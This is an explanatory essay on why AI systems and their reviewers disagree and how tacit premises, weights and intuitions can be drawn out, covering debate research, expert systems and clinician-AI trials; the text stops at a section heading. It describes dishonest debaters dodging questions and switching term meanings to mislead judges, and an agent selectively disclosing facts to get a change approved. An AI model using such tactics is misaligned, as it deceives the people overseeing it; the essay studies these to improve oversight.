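# Eliciting the tacit background behind disagreements between AI systems and their reviewers

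## How the same considerations lead to different verdicts

An AI system that writes code, reads medical scans or screens documents usually works under a reviewer, the person or model that checks its verdict. A verdict is the conclusion that either of them reaches on a case, such as approve or reject. When the two disagree, asking both for their reasons works well if one side has overlooked something, but badly if both give the same reasons. The difference must then come from the tacit background of their verdicts, which is whatever led to them other than the stated considerations (the reasons that someone has put into words and that both sides can see). Philosophers, sociologists and economists studied this background in people long before anyone had to review the work of an AI system.

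In a hypothetical case, an AI agent maintains software that cleans patient records from several dozen hospitals. It proposes a new version that runs twice as fast, passes every test and drops 2% of the rows. The agent and its reviewer agree on these facts, but the agent approves the change and the reviewer rejects it. They disagree because each makes an unstated assumption about the dropped rows. The agent assumes they are garbled entries scattered evenly across the records, while the reviewer expects most of them to come from one hospital, perhaps one that writes dates in an odd format. If the dataset has 100,000 rows, the change removes 2,000 of them, and a small hospital that contributed 2,500 could lose most of its patients from the next study.

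In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin calls the missing step between facts and a conclusion a warrant. When someone makes a claim, a listener can ask "What have you got to go on?" to request the facts, which Toulmin calls data. A listener who accepts the facts can still ask "How do you get there?", meaning why they support the claim. The answer is the warrant, a general rule of the form "given data D, one may take it that C". In Toulmin's example, a speaker concludes that Harry is a British subject because he was born in Bermuda, and leaves out the rule that people born in Bermuda are British subjects.

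More facts do not answer a challenge to a warrant, because the reviewer can ask of each new fact how it supports the conclusion. The agent could add timings on larger files and the reviewer could add the exact row count, and they would be no closer to agreement. The agent's warrant is roughly that a change that passes the tests and loses a few rows does not affect the results. Toulmin's fuller scheme allows for exceptions to a warrant, such as the reviewer's worry that the lost rows are concentrated in one group. He also warned against separating data and warrants too sharply, since one sentence can serve as both. For example, "The dropped rows are noise" is a checkable factual claim and also the agent's justification for ignoring them.

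### Premises, weights and intuitions

The agent's belief about the rows is a tacit premise, meaning a belief or a reading of a term that someone treats as settled and so does not mention. Once someone notices it, this kind of background is the easiest to deal with. In this case, anyone can count the dropped rows by hospital. The question "Which hospitals did they come from?" is a crux, a sub-question whose answer could change someone's verdict.

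Tacit premises also cause problems in real reviewing. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers in Nature-family journals, includes a task in which an AI "meta-reviewer" had to predict whether two human experts would agree about a criticism. In 30 cases it predicted a split and the experts agreed. In one of these, the system gave credit to the paper's defence that its scope might excuse a low positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct), and gave too little weight to a standard that experts in the field share and do not need to spell out to each other. The system also made the opposite error. On a paper about a distant blazar, a galaxy with a jet pointing at Earth, it checked one formula, confidently rated the criticism incorrect and predicted that both experts would agree. They split because one of them had taken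 a broader view of the point.

In a variation of the invented example, both sides know about the hospital risk and put it at one in ten. The agent counts a skewed dataset as five times as bad as the extra speed is good, and the reviewer counts it as fifty times as bad. The expected harm is then half the benefit for the agent (0.1 × 5 = 0.5) and five times the benefit for the reviewer (0.1 × 50 = 5). They agree on every fact and probability but reach opposite verdicts because their implicit weights differ. An implicit weight is how much a consideration actually counts in someone's verdicts, whatever they say about it, and both of them might say that data quality matters a great deal.

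In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) prompted five copies of one language model to moderate online content from different perspectives, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove each of 600 items from a hate-speech collection. In 76 cases, the copies reasoned alike but decided differently. Wawer and Chudziak call this convergent disagreement and interpret it as the copies giving different weights to parts of a shared description of the case. Human annotators also disagreed most about these items, with a mean disagreement of 0.782 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the figure was 0.751 for the 382 items on which the copies differed in both reasoning and decision, so the human data barely distinguish the two groups.

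Reading convergent disagreement as a matter of weights has a further problem. Wawer and Chudziak measured whether two agents reasoned alike by how similar in meaning their texts were. In the original hospital example, the agent and reviewer would write almost the same text, with the same three facts in it, but they disagree about a premise. Similar reasons with opposite verdicts are therefore a good sign that tacit background is involved, but they don't show which kind.

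The remaining kind of background, trained intuition, is the hardest to elicit. It is a disposition to judge, learned from many examples, that its holder cannot put into words. Suppose the reviewer has no theory about hospitals but has worked with patient data for fifteen years, and a speed-up that loses 2% of the rows simply looks wrong to them. The agent may have a trained intuition too, if its training rewarded it over thousands of tasks for code that passes tests.

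The classic account of tacit knowledge is *Tacit Knowing* (1962), in which the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi starts from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how, or with an entirely wrong idea of how. We recognize a familiar face at a glance, though most descriptions of it would fit millions of other people. British police at the time built likenesses from a file of 550 facial features, but still used the result only as one clue among others. Medical students read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but have to learn at the bedside what it looks like.

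Polanyi's explanation is that an expert relies on many small clues while attending to the whole they make up. He calls awareness of the clues subsidiary and awareness of the whole focal, and holds that nobody can have both kinds of awareness of the same thing at once. For example, a batsman who looks at the bat misplays the stroke. If this is right, asking an expert to list the clues may produce a poor list and temporarily worsen the expert's performance.

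The list may also be wrong. Polanyi cites an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but they named the wrong ones when the experimenters asked which syllables these were. But Polanyi accepted that an outsider can recover part of what the performer cannot tell. For example, studies of movement can identify muscular acts that go into a skill. Polanyi wrote about people, so applying his ideas to AI models is an analogy, though a fairly close one. A model's dispositions are stored in billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nothing guarantees that the model can describe them.

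These kinds of disagreement need different treatment. Counting rows settles the premise about the hospital, but no count will settle how bad a skewed dataset is. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that when people work with AI agents, uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may call for negotiation. It adds that people may legitimately rank values differently, in which case their disagreement need not mean anyone has made an error.

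### Why the background stays unspoken

People leave tacit background out of a discussion because it seems settled, because they can't put it into words, or because they gain by withholding it. The sociologist Harry Collins found all three reasons in a study of experimental physicists, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). For about 20 years, a group in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals have an extremely high quality factor, a measure of how long an object rings after a blow. Their figures went up to 400 million. Teams at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian results.

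A laboratory does not write down what it takes for granted. A difficult experiment has an indefinite number of variables that might matter, and Collins describes how one team does not realise that another needs to be told about some of them, while the other team does not know what to ask. Sometimes a team does something a certain way without noticing that it matters. Other knowledge cannot be put into words. One person has to show some of it to another by pointing or by letting them feel it, and some is like the ability to speak one's native language grammatically, which people pick up without knowing how they do it.

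People also keep some knowledge secret. Scientists may want to keep the tricks of the trade to themselves, and the Moscow group apparently did nothing to dispel the idea that it had special crystals developed for military purposes. Mirsky and colleagues note that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even when every disclosed fact is true. For example, an agent that wants its change accepted could report the speed and the tests but not where the rows came from. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which studies meetings that end in false agreement, likewise distinguishes premises that a participant treats as settled from goals that a participant pursues without saying so.

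In the sapphire case, personal contact convinced the Glasgow physicists where reports had not. Members of the group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and within a few days the care with which the Russians worked had changed their minds, before they had seen a single high measurement. Neither that visit nor a Moscow physicist's week in Glasgow afterwards produced a high reading. The group finally measured a value above 100 million in June 1999, during a second week-long visit to Glasgow. They turned out to be right, but they had come to agree without anyone stating what had divided them, so agreement alone is poor evidence that the tacit background has been made explicit.

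### What Aumann's theorem implies about lasting disagreement

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann considered two people who start with the same probabilities for everything (the same priors) and then receive different evidence. Each arrives at a new probability for some event, called a posterior. Aumann proved that if these posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal. The posteriors are common knowledge if both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

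His example is a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they announce these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2 without having to describe the evidence. In a passage on Econlib, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson make the general point that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

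The proof starts by grouping together the possible states of the world that person 1 cannot tell apart, then doing the same for person 2. If the posteriors q1 and q2 are common knowledge, there is a set of states P that contains the true state and is made up of whole groups for person 1 and also for person 2. Throughout P, the posteriors are q1 and q2. Within each of person 1's groups Pj inside P, the event A has probability q1, so p(A and Pj) = q1 × p(Pj). Adding these up gives p(A and P) = q1 × p(P). The same sum over person 2's groups gives p(A and P) = q2 × p(P). Since both people use the same prior p, q1 equals q2.

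Two people who know each other's probabilities can still disagree if those probabilities are not common knowledge. Aumann gives a case with four equally likely states in which one person holds 1/2 and the other 1/3. Each knows the other's number, but one of them cannot be sure that the other knows. A single exchange may not be enough either. If each person makes an unknown number of tosses, a report of 2/3 could come from one toss or from four, and it takes several rounds of announcements to resolve the ambiguity.

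Suppose the agent puts the chance that the rows come from one hospital at 5%, the reviewer puts it at 60%, and neither moves after hearing the other. Under the theorem, a difference in evidence cannot fully explain this. They may have started with different expectations about how hospital data go wrong, or one may think the other reasons badly. Aumann granted that people who respect each other's opinions nevertheless "disagree heartily", and suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic bias. In either case, the cause is something neither has stated. The theorem is also limited for review because it covers the probability of an event but not what to do about it, so two parties can satisfy every condition, agree that the probability is one in ten, and still disagree about the weights.

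Real reviewers and models do not satisfy the conditions, and the assumption of a common prior is the least realistic. Aran Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers it too strong even for two humans and works out how many messages agreement takes without it. With a common prior, two agents can come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages proportional to 1/(δε²), regardless of the problem's size. Without one, Nayebi's bound grows with D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of states the task could be in. A case described by thirty yes-or-no features already has more than a billion states. The bound also assumes ideally rational agents with unlimited computing power.

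People and models must also update their beliefs correctly, by Bayes' rule, which fixes how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally break this rule when evidence arrives in a conversation. The same models did far better when they could reason at length and run code, even closely approximating answers that have no exact formula. This removes much of the difficulty of updating, but Filbry and colleagues gave the models a prior, the probabilities to start from, and nobody supplies one for a disputed code change.

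The form of the exchange can also affect the verdict. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) analysed two agents that hold different pieces of a chain of evidence and take turns to speak. If they exchange exact probabilities, each message conveys one more piece, and they reach the conclusion they would have reached with full information. If they exchange only their preferred action, every message can repeat what the first speaker's first piece of evidence implied. In one version with three pieces, the pair then settles on the wrong action a quarter of the time. A reviewer and an agent who exchange only "approve" and "reject" are in much the same position. Asking for probabilities only partly solves the problem. On a maze task, the probabilities that language models stated were often so biased that they helped no more than actions alone, until Shi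 and colleagues corrected them.

Agreement does not prove that a verdict is correct. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making the decisions of AI agents auditable, points out that Aumann-style exchange converges whether or not the claim is true. Copies of one model come closer to sharing a prior than most pairs of reviewers do, so they also tend to share mistakes. If a second copy of the agent reviewed the data-cleaning change, it might well make the same assumption about noise, and then no disagreement would alert anyone to it.

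### Debate, consultancy, runs and written reasoning

Much of the research on bringing out tacit background uses debate, in which two AI systems or people argue for opposing answers before a judge, the person or model that decides who won. "Judge" can also mean a model that scores outputs. Debate is attractive because each debater has a motive to expose what the other leaves out. A debater arguing against the data-cleaning change, for example, would have good reason to ask where the rows came from. Some debates allow cross-examination, in which one side answers questions that commit it to a position or expose an inconsistency.

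The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge may ask questions. Only the judge has a reason to raise what the adviser leaves out, and the judge may not know what to ask.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine sets of questions with known answers, using judges that were mostly weaker than the debaters. On every set, judges were right more often after a debate than after a consultancy. Kenton and colleagues warned that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had read an article that the judge had not. When both sides had the same information, debate gave a small advantage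 or none. The dropped-rows case is closer to this second setting, because the agent and reviewer have the same facts.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can finish the same task differently each time. One complete attempt is a run, which papers often call a rollout. If the agent approves the change in 14 runs out of 20, something that varies between the runs is affecting its verdict, and comparing them may show what it is. Shi and colleagues used the spread of answers over repeated runs as an alternative to asking a model how confident it was.

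Most current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. A reviewer looking for a tacit premise will sometimes find it there, but written reasoning can omit factors that influenced the answer, as Mirsky and colleagues point out, and people may accept a fluent explanation that doesn't identify the real basis of a recommendation. A judge may also not see the reasoning. In the debates that Kenton and colleagues ran, the debaters reasoned in a private section, and the judge read only the arguments.

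### How to test whether a method works

A method for eliciting background produces a statement such as "the agent assumed that the lost rows were random", which may be false. Researchers have checked the truth of such statements in four ways.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy with and without the procedure by counting how often the judge's decisions matched a known answer. Accuracy is what a reviewer most cares about, but it is only indirect evidence about tacit background, because a judge can get the answer right while the decisive premise stays hidden. Many of the cases where reviewers most need help also have no known answer.

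Experimenters can also plant the background themselves. Liu and colleagues gave simulated participants conflicting assumptions, generated conversations in which nobody voiced them, and counted how many a questioner recovered. Because the experimenters know what they planted, they can also count what the questioner missed. The conversations can contain other real disagreements that nobody planted, but Liu and colleagues left those out of the score. The approach also loses some realism, because somebody has to write down a premise before planting it, so the results reveal little about intuitions that are hard to put into words.

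A reviewer's explanation can be tested against their behaviour. If the reviewer rejected the change because of the hospital, they should approve a version that loses 2% of the rows evenly across all hospitals. If they still say no, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. Lazarus and McCleary's subjects would have failed such a test, because the syllables they named were not the ones they reacted to. However, a rule can predict verdicts well without being the reason for them. For instance, the hospital with odd dates might also be the smallest, and the reviewer might be protecting small hospitals.

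Another approach is to ask the parties. Liu and colleagues took their questions to 18 real meetings and had the participants confirm which disagreements they had not voiced. This works best for premises, which people tend to recognise when they see them in writing. It works less well for intuitions, because a person may accept any plausible story, and for secrets, because the person who knows the answer has a reason to deny it. With an AI agent, "yes, I assumed that" is also just more text from the model, so somebody still has to change the rows and see what the agent does.

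## Doctors who disagree with diagnostic systems

In the 1970s, a doctor who disagreed with the medical program MYCIN could inspect every step behind its conclusion. MYCIN identified the bacteria probably causing an infection and recommended antibiotics. It used rules that people had written, of the form "if these conditions hold, there is evidence of this strength for that conclusion". To answer a question, MYCIN looked for rules that could settle it, then for rules that could establish their conditions, and so on back to facts about the patient.

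The computer scientist Randall Davis built TEIRESIAS, a companion program to MYCIN, for experts who thought that MYCIN had made a mistake. In *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1979), Davis argues that a general question such as "What should I know about the patient?" is hard for an expert to answer. It is much easier to look at one case that the program got wrong, with all the facts and every step of the reasoning, and say what the program would have needed to know to avoid the error.

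### One session with TEIRESIAS

Davis printed a complete session from December 1975. MYCIN had concluded that a patient's bloodstream infection probably came from *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert rejected *Pseudomonas* and said that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*, should have been on the list. TEIRESIAS started with *Pseudomonas* and displayed the rule that had put it there, Rule 184. The rule assigns weak evidence (0.3) to *Pseudomonas* if the organism is rod-shaped, gram-negative (a result on a standard staining test), able to live with or without oxygen, and of no known category.

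The expert accepted the rule but said its condition about the category was false in this case, because MYCIN should have placed the organism among the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. TEIRESIAS then displayed two rules that could have put the organism in that category and marked the condition on which each had failed. One covered only infections that patients catch in hospital, and this patient had caught the infection elsewhere. The other applied only to organisms whose staining result was unknown. The expert judged both rules correct and agreed that neither should have applied. This narrowed the disagreement about the whole diagnosis to one missing rule, which would put this organism in this category.

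The expert typed a rule that if the patient has a primary bloodstream infection and the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body, there is strong evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS at first mistakenly parsed each condition as two, and the expert corrected this with a few commands.

The program then compared the new rule with what Davis calls a rule model, a statistical summary of existing rules on the same topic. Six rules already assigned a category to an organism. Those that included the infection and the site of the culture as conditions typically also included the portal of entry, the place where the organism entered the body. The new rule did not, so TEIRESIAS suggested adding the gut as the portal of entry, since that was where this patient's organism had entered, and the expert agreed. Without that condition, the rule would also have applied to a patient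 whose infection had entered through the skin. The expert may have taken the gut for granted because it was true of the patient at hand, which would make it a tacit premise.

TEIRESIAS also asked the expert for a written reason for the rule. Davis included this step because MYCIN's experts had sometimes come across old rules that seemed to make very little sense, and could not tell why anyone had added them. The program then repeated the consultation. This time *Pseudomonas* was not on the list. Both missing bacteria were, because another rule needed the category before it could suggest them.

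The session shows how the program works but is weak evidence that it works in practice. Davis created the error by deleting one rule, and the log names the expert as "Dr. Davis". A doctor with a real objection would not know in advance that exactly one rule was missing. Davis thought the approach suited nearly complete systems and problems that people solve by reasoning explicitly from distinct principles. He did not expect it to work well for tasks such as recognizing a scene, so it offers little help with trained intuitions.

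The prompts can also mislead. A rule model reflects the rules people have already written, including any accidental patterns, and Davis warned that the system could "continue stubbornly down the wrong path" if those rules were a poor guide. An expert might also accept a suggested condition only because it sounds plausible. To test this, someone could describe the same patient with a different portal of entry and see whether the expert still chose Enterobacteriaceae.

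### Ripple-down rules

TEIRESIAS relies on experts being able to state a general rule once they can see where one is needed. Paul Compton and his colleagues in Sydney came to doubt this while maintaining GARVAN-ES1, a system that added clinical comments to laboratory reports. Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, argued that experts "never report on how they reach a decision" and instead justify why the decision is correct. The justification changes with the context. For example, a pathologist will mention different features when ruling out one disease than when ruling out another. Compton and Jansen held that such justifications are accurate and adequate in context, but cause problems when taken out of it.

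The evidence for this claim is what the team saw while maintaining the system, as *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* (1998) recounts. That is limited evidence for a word as strong as "never". The claim does fit Polanyi's account of skills that people cannot describe, and it led to ripple-down rules, a practical method that stores each justification with the case that prompted it.

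Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, sets out the procedure:

1. The system gives its conclusion on a new case, and the expert rejects it and enters the right one.
2. The system displays the earlier case for which an expert wrote the rule that has just gone wrong. This is the rule's cornerstone case.
3. The expert picks one or more features that separate the new case from the cornerstone case.
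4. The system stores those features and the new conclusion as an exception to the old rule. The new case becomes the cornerstone case of the exception.

The old rule stays in place, unchanged. The exception can apply only where the old rule already does, and it cannot affect the old cornerstone case because that case lacks the features the expert picked.

Richards illustrates this with animals. The first is a frog, which croaks and reproduces in water, and the expert writes the rule "if it croaks, it is a frog". The second is a toad, which also croaks and reproduces in water but has short back legs and black spots. The system classifies it as a frog. When the expert objects, the system displays the original frog for comparison, and the expert has to distinguish the two by the legs, the spots or both. Suppose the expert picks the spots. The system now classifies a croaking animal as a toad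 if it has black spots and as a frog otherwise. This rule will fail on the first frog with black spots. The expert will then see the toad next to the new frog, notice the legs, and add an exception to the exception.

In the data-cleaning example, the reviewer might have approved an earlier change because it passed every test. If shown that change beside the new one, the reviewer would probably point to the dropped rows as the difference. If a later change dropped only duplicate rows and the reviewer wanted to approve it, another comparison would show that the reviewer's concern is losing patients. The reviewer would never have to write a general policy on deleting data.

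Picking a difference is far easier than listing everything that matters, but the difference an expert picks may not be the real reason for their judgment. Someone who recognizes toads by their general look could pick black spots just because they are one of the options. Ripple-down rules can tolerate this because a badly chosen feature will eventually lead to a wrong conclusion, which prompts the expert to add another exception.

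### Results from pathology laboratories

The first ripple-down system in routine use, PEIRS, commented on chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, gives the figures. PEIRS started with about 200 rules and ended with about 2,000, all written by a chemical pathology registrar. Each day it commented on about 100 of the laboratory's 500 reports, and a pathologist checked the comments. The hospital stopped using PEIRS when it installed a new information system that could not send cases to it.

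Members of the PEIRS group then helped found a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, to sell the method. Its customers use more than 800 knowledge bases and generate over 28 million patient reports a year, according to the appendix, which discloses that Compton owns a small share of the company. Pathologists typically need only a minute or two to add a rule, because they have already noticed what is wrong with the comment in front of them. For one knowledge base that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years, they spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in later years.

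Beamtree (2023), which markets the RippleDown software, describes a study of more than 7.5 million reports from 12 laboratories between April and September 2011. The laboratories released 85.4% of them without a pathologist checking the individual report. The pathologists who write the rules also decide which kinds of result need checking, so this figure measures how much they trusted the system, not the share of its comments that were correct.

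*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) found from the company's logs that experts were still adding to their knowledge bases after years of use. Some of these additions must reflect new tests and changes in medical practice. But experts would also keep adding knowledge if they could state what they know only when a case calls for it. This suggests that a reviewer's first list of reasons will rarely be complete.

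### What is lost with a neural network

Both methods need a record of which rule produced the verdict, and a neural network has no such rule. It computes a verdict from a scan using a very large number of numerical settings, and usually no single setting stands for a condition such as "caught in hospital". So a doctor who rejects the verdict cannot mark one condition as false or attach an exception to the step that went wrong. There is also no cornerstone case, because thousands of training examples shaped the settings together.

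Developers can retrain the network on the corrected case, but this may change its diagnoses in other cases. They can test it on old cases to catch such changes, much as a ripple-down system protects its cornerstone cases. They can also add a rule outside the network that overrides it in certain situations. These measures may fix the error without anyone learning what the network had relied on.

Many systems offer an explanation alongside the verdict. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, accept that explanations sometimes help, but cite doubts about whether they improve users' understanding and signs that they can create a false sense of justification. An explanation may also omit the real reason for the verdict. Another option is to give doctors evidence of how reliable the system is, without trying to explain how it works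 inside. This helps a doctor decide how much to trust the system in general, but doesn't show what the system assumed about a particular patient.

### Whether to defer, overrule or ask someone else

A doctor who cannot trace how a system reached its recommendation must still decide what to do. Pozzi and colleagues use an invented case to examine three existing proposals for how to decide. A 75-year-old with chronic kidney disease and a history of gut bleeding arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan finds a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. Untreated lung clots can kill, but blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, and the guidelines do not settle what to do about a clot this small. An imaginary AI system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as clinicians, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The experienced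 Dr. Parker prefers to give no drugs and monitor the patient closely.

Some argue that Dr. Parker should defer to PE-TER, because a system trained on a great deal of expert knowledge, with a record of high accuracy, is at least as likely to be right as the doctor. Pozzi and colleagues reply that researchers often exaggerate such accuracy, and that accuracy in reading scans does not settle which treatment to choose. Dr. Parker can also see the patient and has heard that they are worried about blood thinners because of earlier bad experiences. The doctor, unlike PE-TER, will also have to answer to the patient for the decision.

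Another proposal is that the doctor should overrule the system. Many guidelines, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, require that a human be able to do so. Pozzi and colleagues object that these texts do not specify when overruling is right, and that a doctor who simply discards the recommendation loses whatever was useful in it. To show the danger, they cite the 2015 Alton Towers rollercoaster crash, in which staff overrode a computerized safety system and five people were seriously injured. They acknowledge a lack of documented medical examples. Their objection is also stronger against habitual overruling than against the laws, which allow people to overrule a system but do not tell them to do so every time.

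The philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel instead propose that the doctor should consult a second doctor whenever the system contradicts the first. The two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility. In this case, however, a delay could harm the patient, and the second doctor might recommend yet another treatment. The rule is also limited to disagreements. Pozzi and colleagues point out that a doctor and a system can agree for different reasons and both be wrong, and their agreement may then make the doctor more confident in the error.

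In their view, all three proposals share the mistake of treating disagreement as a contest that one authority has to win. Following an authority, in the sense they use, means setting aside other evidence. They would rather have the doctor treat PE-TER's output as one more piece of evidence and first ask where the disagreement comes from. They consider three sources:

- **Evidence.** PE-TER may have relied mainly on the scan, while Dr. Parker has also seen and talked to the patient.
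- **The weight of the evidence.** Both may know about the earlier bleeding but count it differently against the danger of the clot.
- **Values.** Both may want to avoid risk, with PE-TER guarding against the clot and Dr. Parker against a bleed. The patient's own priorities matter here as well.

The right response depends on the source of the disagreement. The doctor might repeat a test, look for more evidence, change the dose, refer the patient to a specialist, or monitor the patient without resolving the disagreement. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol could cover every such case.

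This explains the problem better than a rule about who wins, and it largely matches the distinction between tacit premises and implicit weights. However, Dr. Parker must still find out which source is at work, and that is the hardest part. A real doctor would see only the recommendation, whereas Pozzi and colleagues can stipulate what PE-TER relied on because they invented it. They concede that the more kinds of information a system takes in, the harder it becomes to see which factors counted.

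A doctor could investigate by entering the case again without the history of bleeding. If PE-TER still recommended a full dose, the history had probably made little difference. The doctor could then enter a much more severe history to help show whether the system ignored bleeding or gave it a low weight.

The source of the disagreement also matters for the compromise that Pozzi and colleagues suggest, in which Dr. Parker considers PE-TER's recommendation and chooses a short course of blood thinners. This might be sensible if the doctor and the system weighed the same risks differently. But if PE-TER's recommendation didn't account for the bleeding, it gives the doctor much less reason to move towards treatment.

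### What happened when clinicians saw the AI system's reasons

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested a procedure that shows clinicians where they disagree with a language model. They instructed the model, OpenAI's GPT-4, to analyse a case and then combine its analysis with the clinician's. A table listed each possible diagnosis, whether the clinician, the model or both had suggested it, and a short critique with evidence for and against. The clinician could then question the model.

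The trial included 70 American doctors, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 43 of them to answer each case with conventional resources before seeing the model's analysis, and 27 to see the model's analysis first. Two physicians scored the answers without knowing which condition each came from. Answers averaged 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when doctors then saw the model's analysis, and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it.

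The second-opinion group provides the more direct evidence about disagreement because these doctors had already chosen an answer before they saw the model's analysis. Afterward, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%).

How much of the gain came from the model's reasons cannot be determined from the trial, because no group saw the model's diagnoses without the critiques and no group reviewed its answers a second time without the model. Fourteen of the 43 doctors in the second-opinion group entered only the required material and asked the model nothing, yet all fourteen changed at least one answer. They may have found the critiques convincing or noticed a diagnosis they had forgotten. The scores do not show whether any doctor identified the premise or weight behind their disagreement with the model.

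The procedure may also have hidden some disagreement. In the second-opinion group, the doctors pasted their own answers into the conversation before the model produced its supposedly independent analysis. Everett and colleagues later examined 29 cases from each group. All three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 48% of the second-opinion cases, compared with 3% of the cases in which the model went first. They interpret this as the model anchoring on the doctor's input, which would mean that some of the agreement in the table came from the model repeating the doctors' diagnoses.

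Doctors can anchor on the model as well. A dermatology experiment gave primary care physicians an AI system's prediction and asked them to list possible skin diseases. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes how the experiment compared a bare prediction and confidence level with three kinds of explanation: similar images, a heat map of the important regions, and a language model's account in plain words. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more to the system if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, especially when the language model's explanation came first. Finding where the doctor and the system really differ would require each to record a verdict and reasons before seeing the other's. In Everett and colleagues' second-opinion group, this would have meant giving the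 model the case in a separate conversation, without the doctor's answers.

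## Cross-examination in OpenAI's physics debates

The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial could question the language model about its diagnoses, but its answers drew on the whole conversation, so its explanation of an earlier statement could change after a doctor objected. Researchers at OpenAI encountered the same problem with human debaters in 2019. They addressed it by putting the questions to a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, before the objection had come up.

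In *Writeup*, their account of this work, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues start with a hiring problem. A company that pays a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson will get lazy and incorrect answers. An AI system trained on the approval of people who know less than it does has a similar incentive to give answers that only look good. The team therefore looked for rules that would let non-experts get correct answers from experts, with human experts standing in for AI systems.

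In each debate, one side defended the correct answer and had to be honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and could mislead the judge. Both debaters knew which answer was right, so they did not really disagree. The experiments are therefore a better test of background that someone deliberately withholds than of premises that nobody has noticed.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of concepts but little mathematics. For example, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water. When it melts, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same? The team wanted puzzles that attentive judges often got wrong but debaters could reliably get right. The team had trouble with one about slinkies because videos showed what happens, but none of the debaters could easily explain why.

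The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes per debate. They had first planned to collect many judgments from online workers and compare them with judgments made without a debate. They switched to a fixed target because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, which a small statistical improvement would not show.

### How free-text debates failed

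In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. These debates did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on a question.

The dishonest debater could avoid answering questions during cross-examination. In a debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same after melting if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "varying" meant and asked a new question in return. Judges found it hard to keep track of which questions each side had answered.

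The dishonest debater could also set the framework by breaking the problem down in a misleading way, then making claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. If the honest debater spent the debate attacking this framework, the judge never heard a proper explanation of the right one.

Stricter formats made questions harder to dodge, but the dishonest debater could still change the meaning of a term. In another iceberg debate, ice containing a large air bubble floated in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

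The trick is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose the ice weighs 900 kg. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, so the ice and trapped air together displace 900 litres, perhaps 750 by the ice and 150 by the air. Once the air has escaped and water has filled the hollow, the ice alone displaces 900 litres. The ice now displaces 150 litres more than before, but the iceberg as a whole displaces the same amount, so no water spills.

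The dishonest debater could say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice if the honest debater denied that the displacement increased, or the ice and air together if the honest debater denied that the water would spill. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged. The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but this did not work reliably in a few hundred characters. The judge could not simply penalize ambiguity either, because the honest debater's arguments would also be ambiguous at that length.

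### Short claims and questions to an earlier copy

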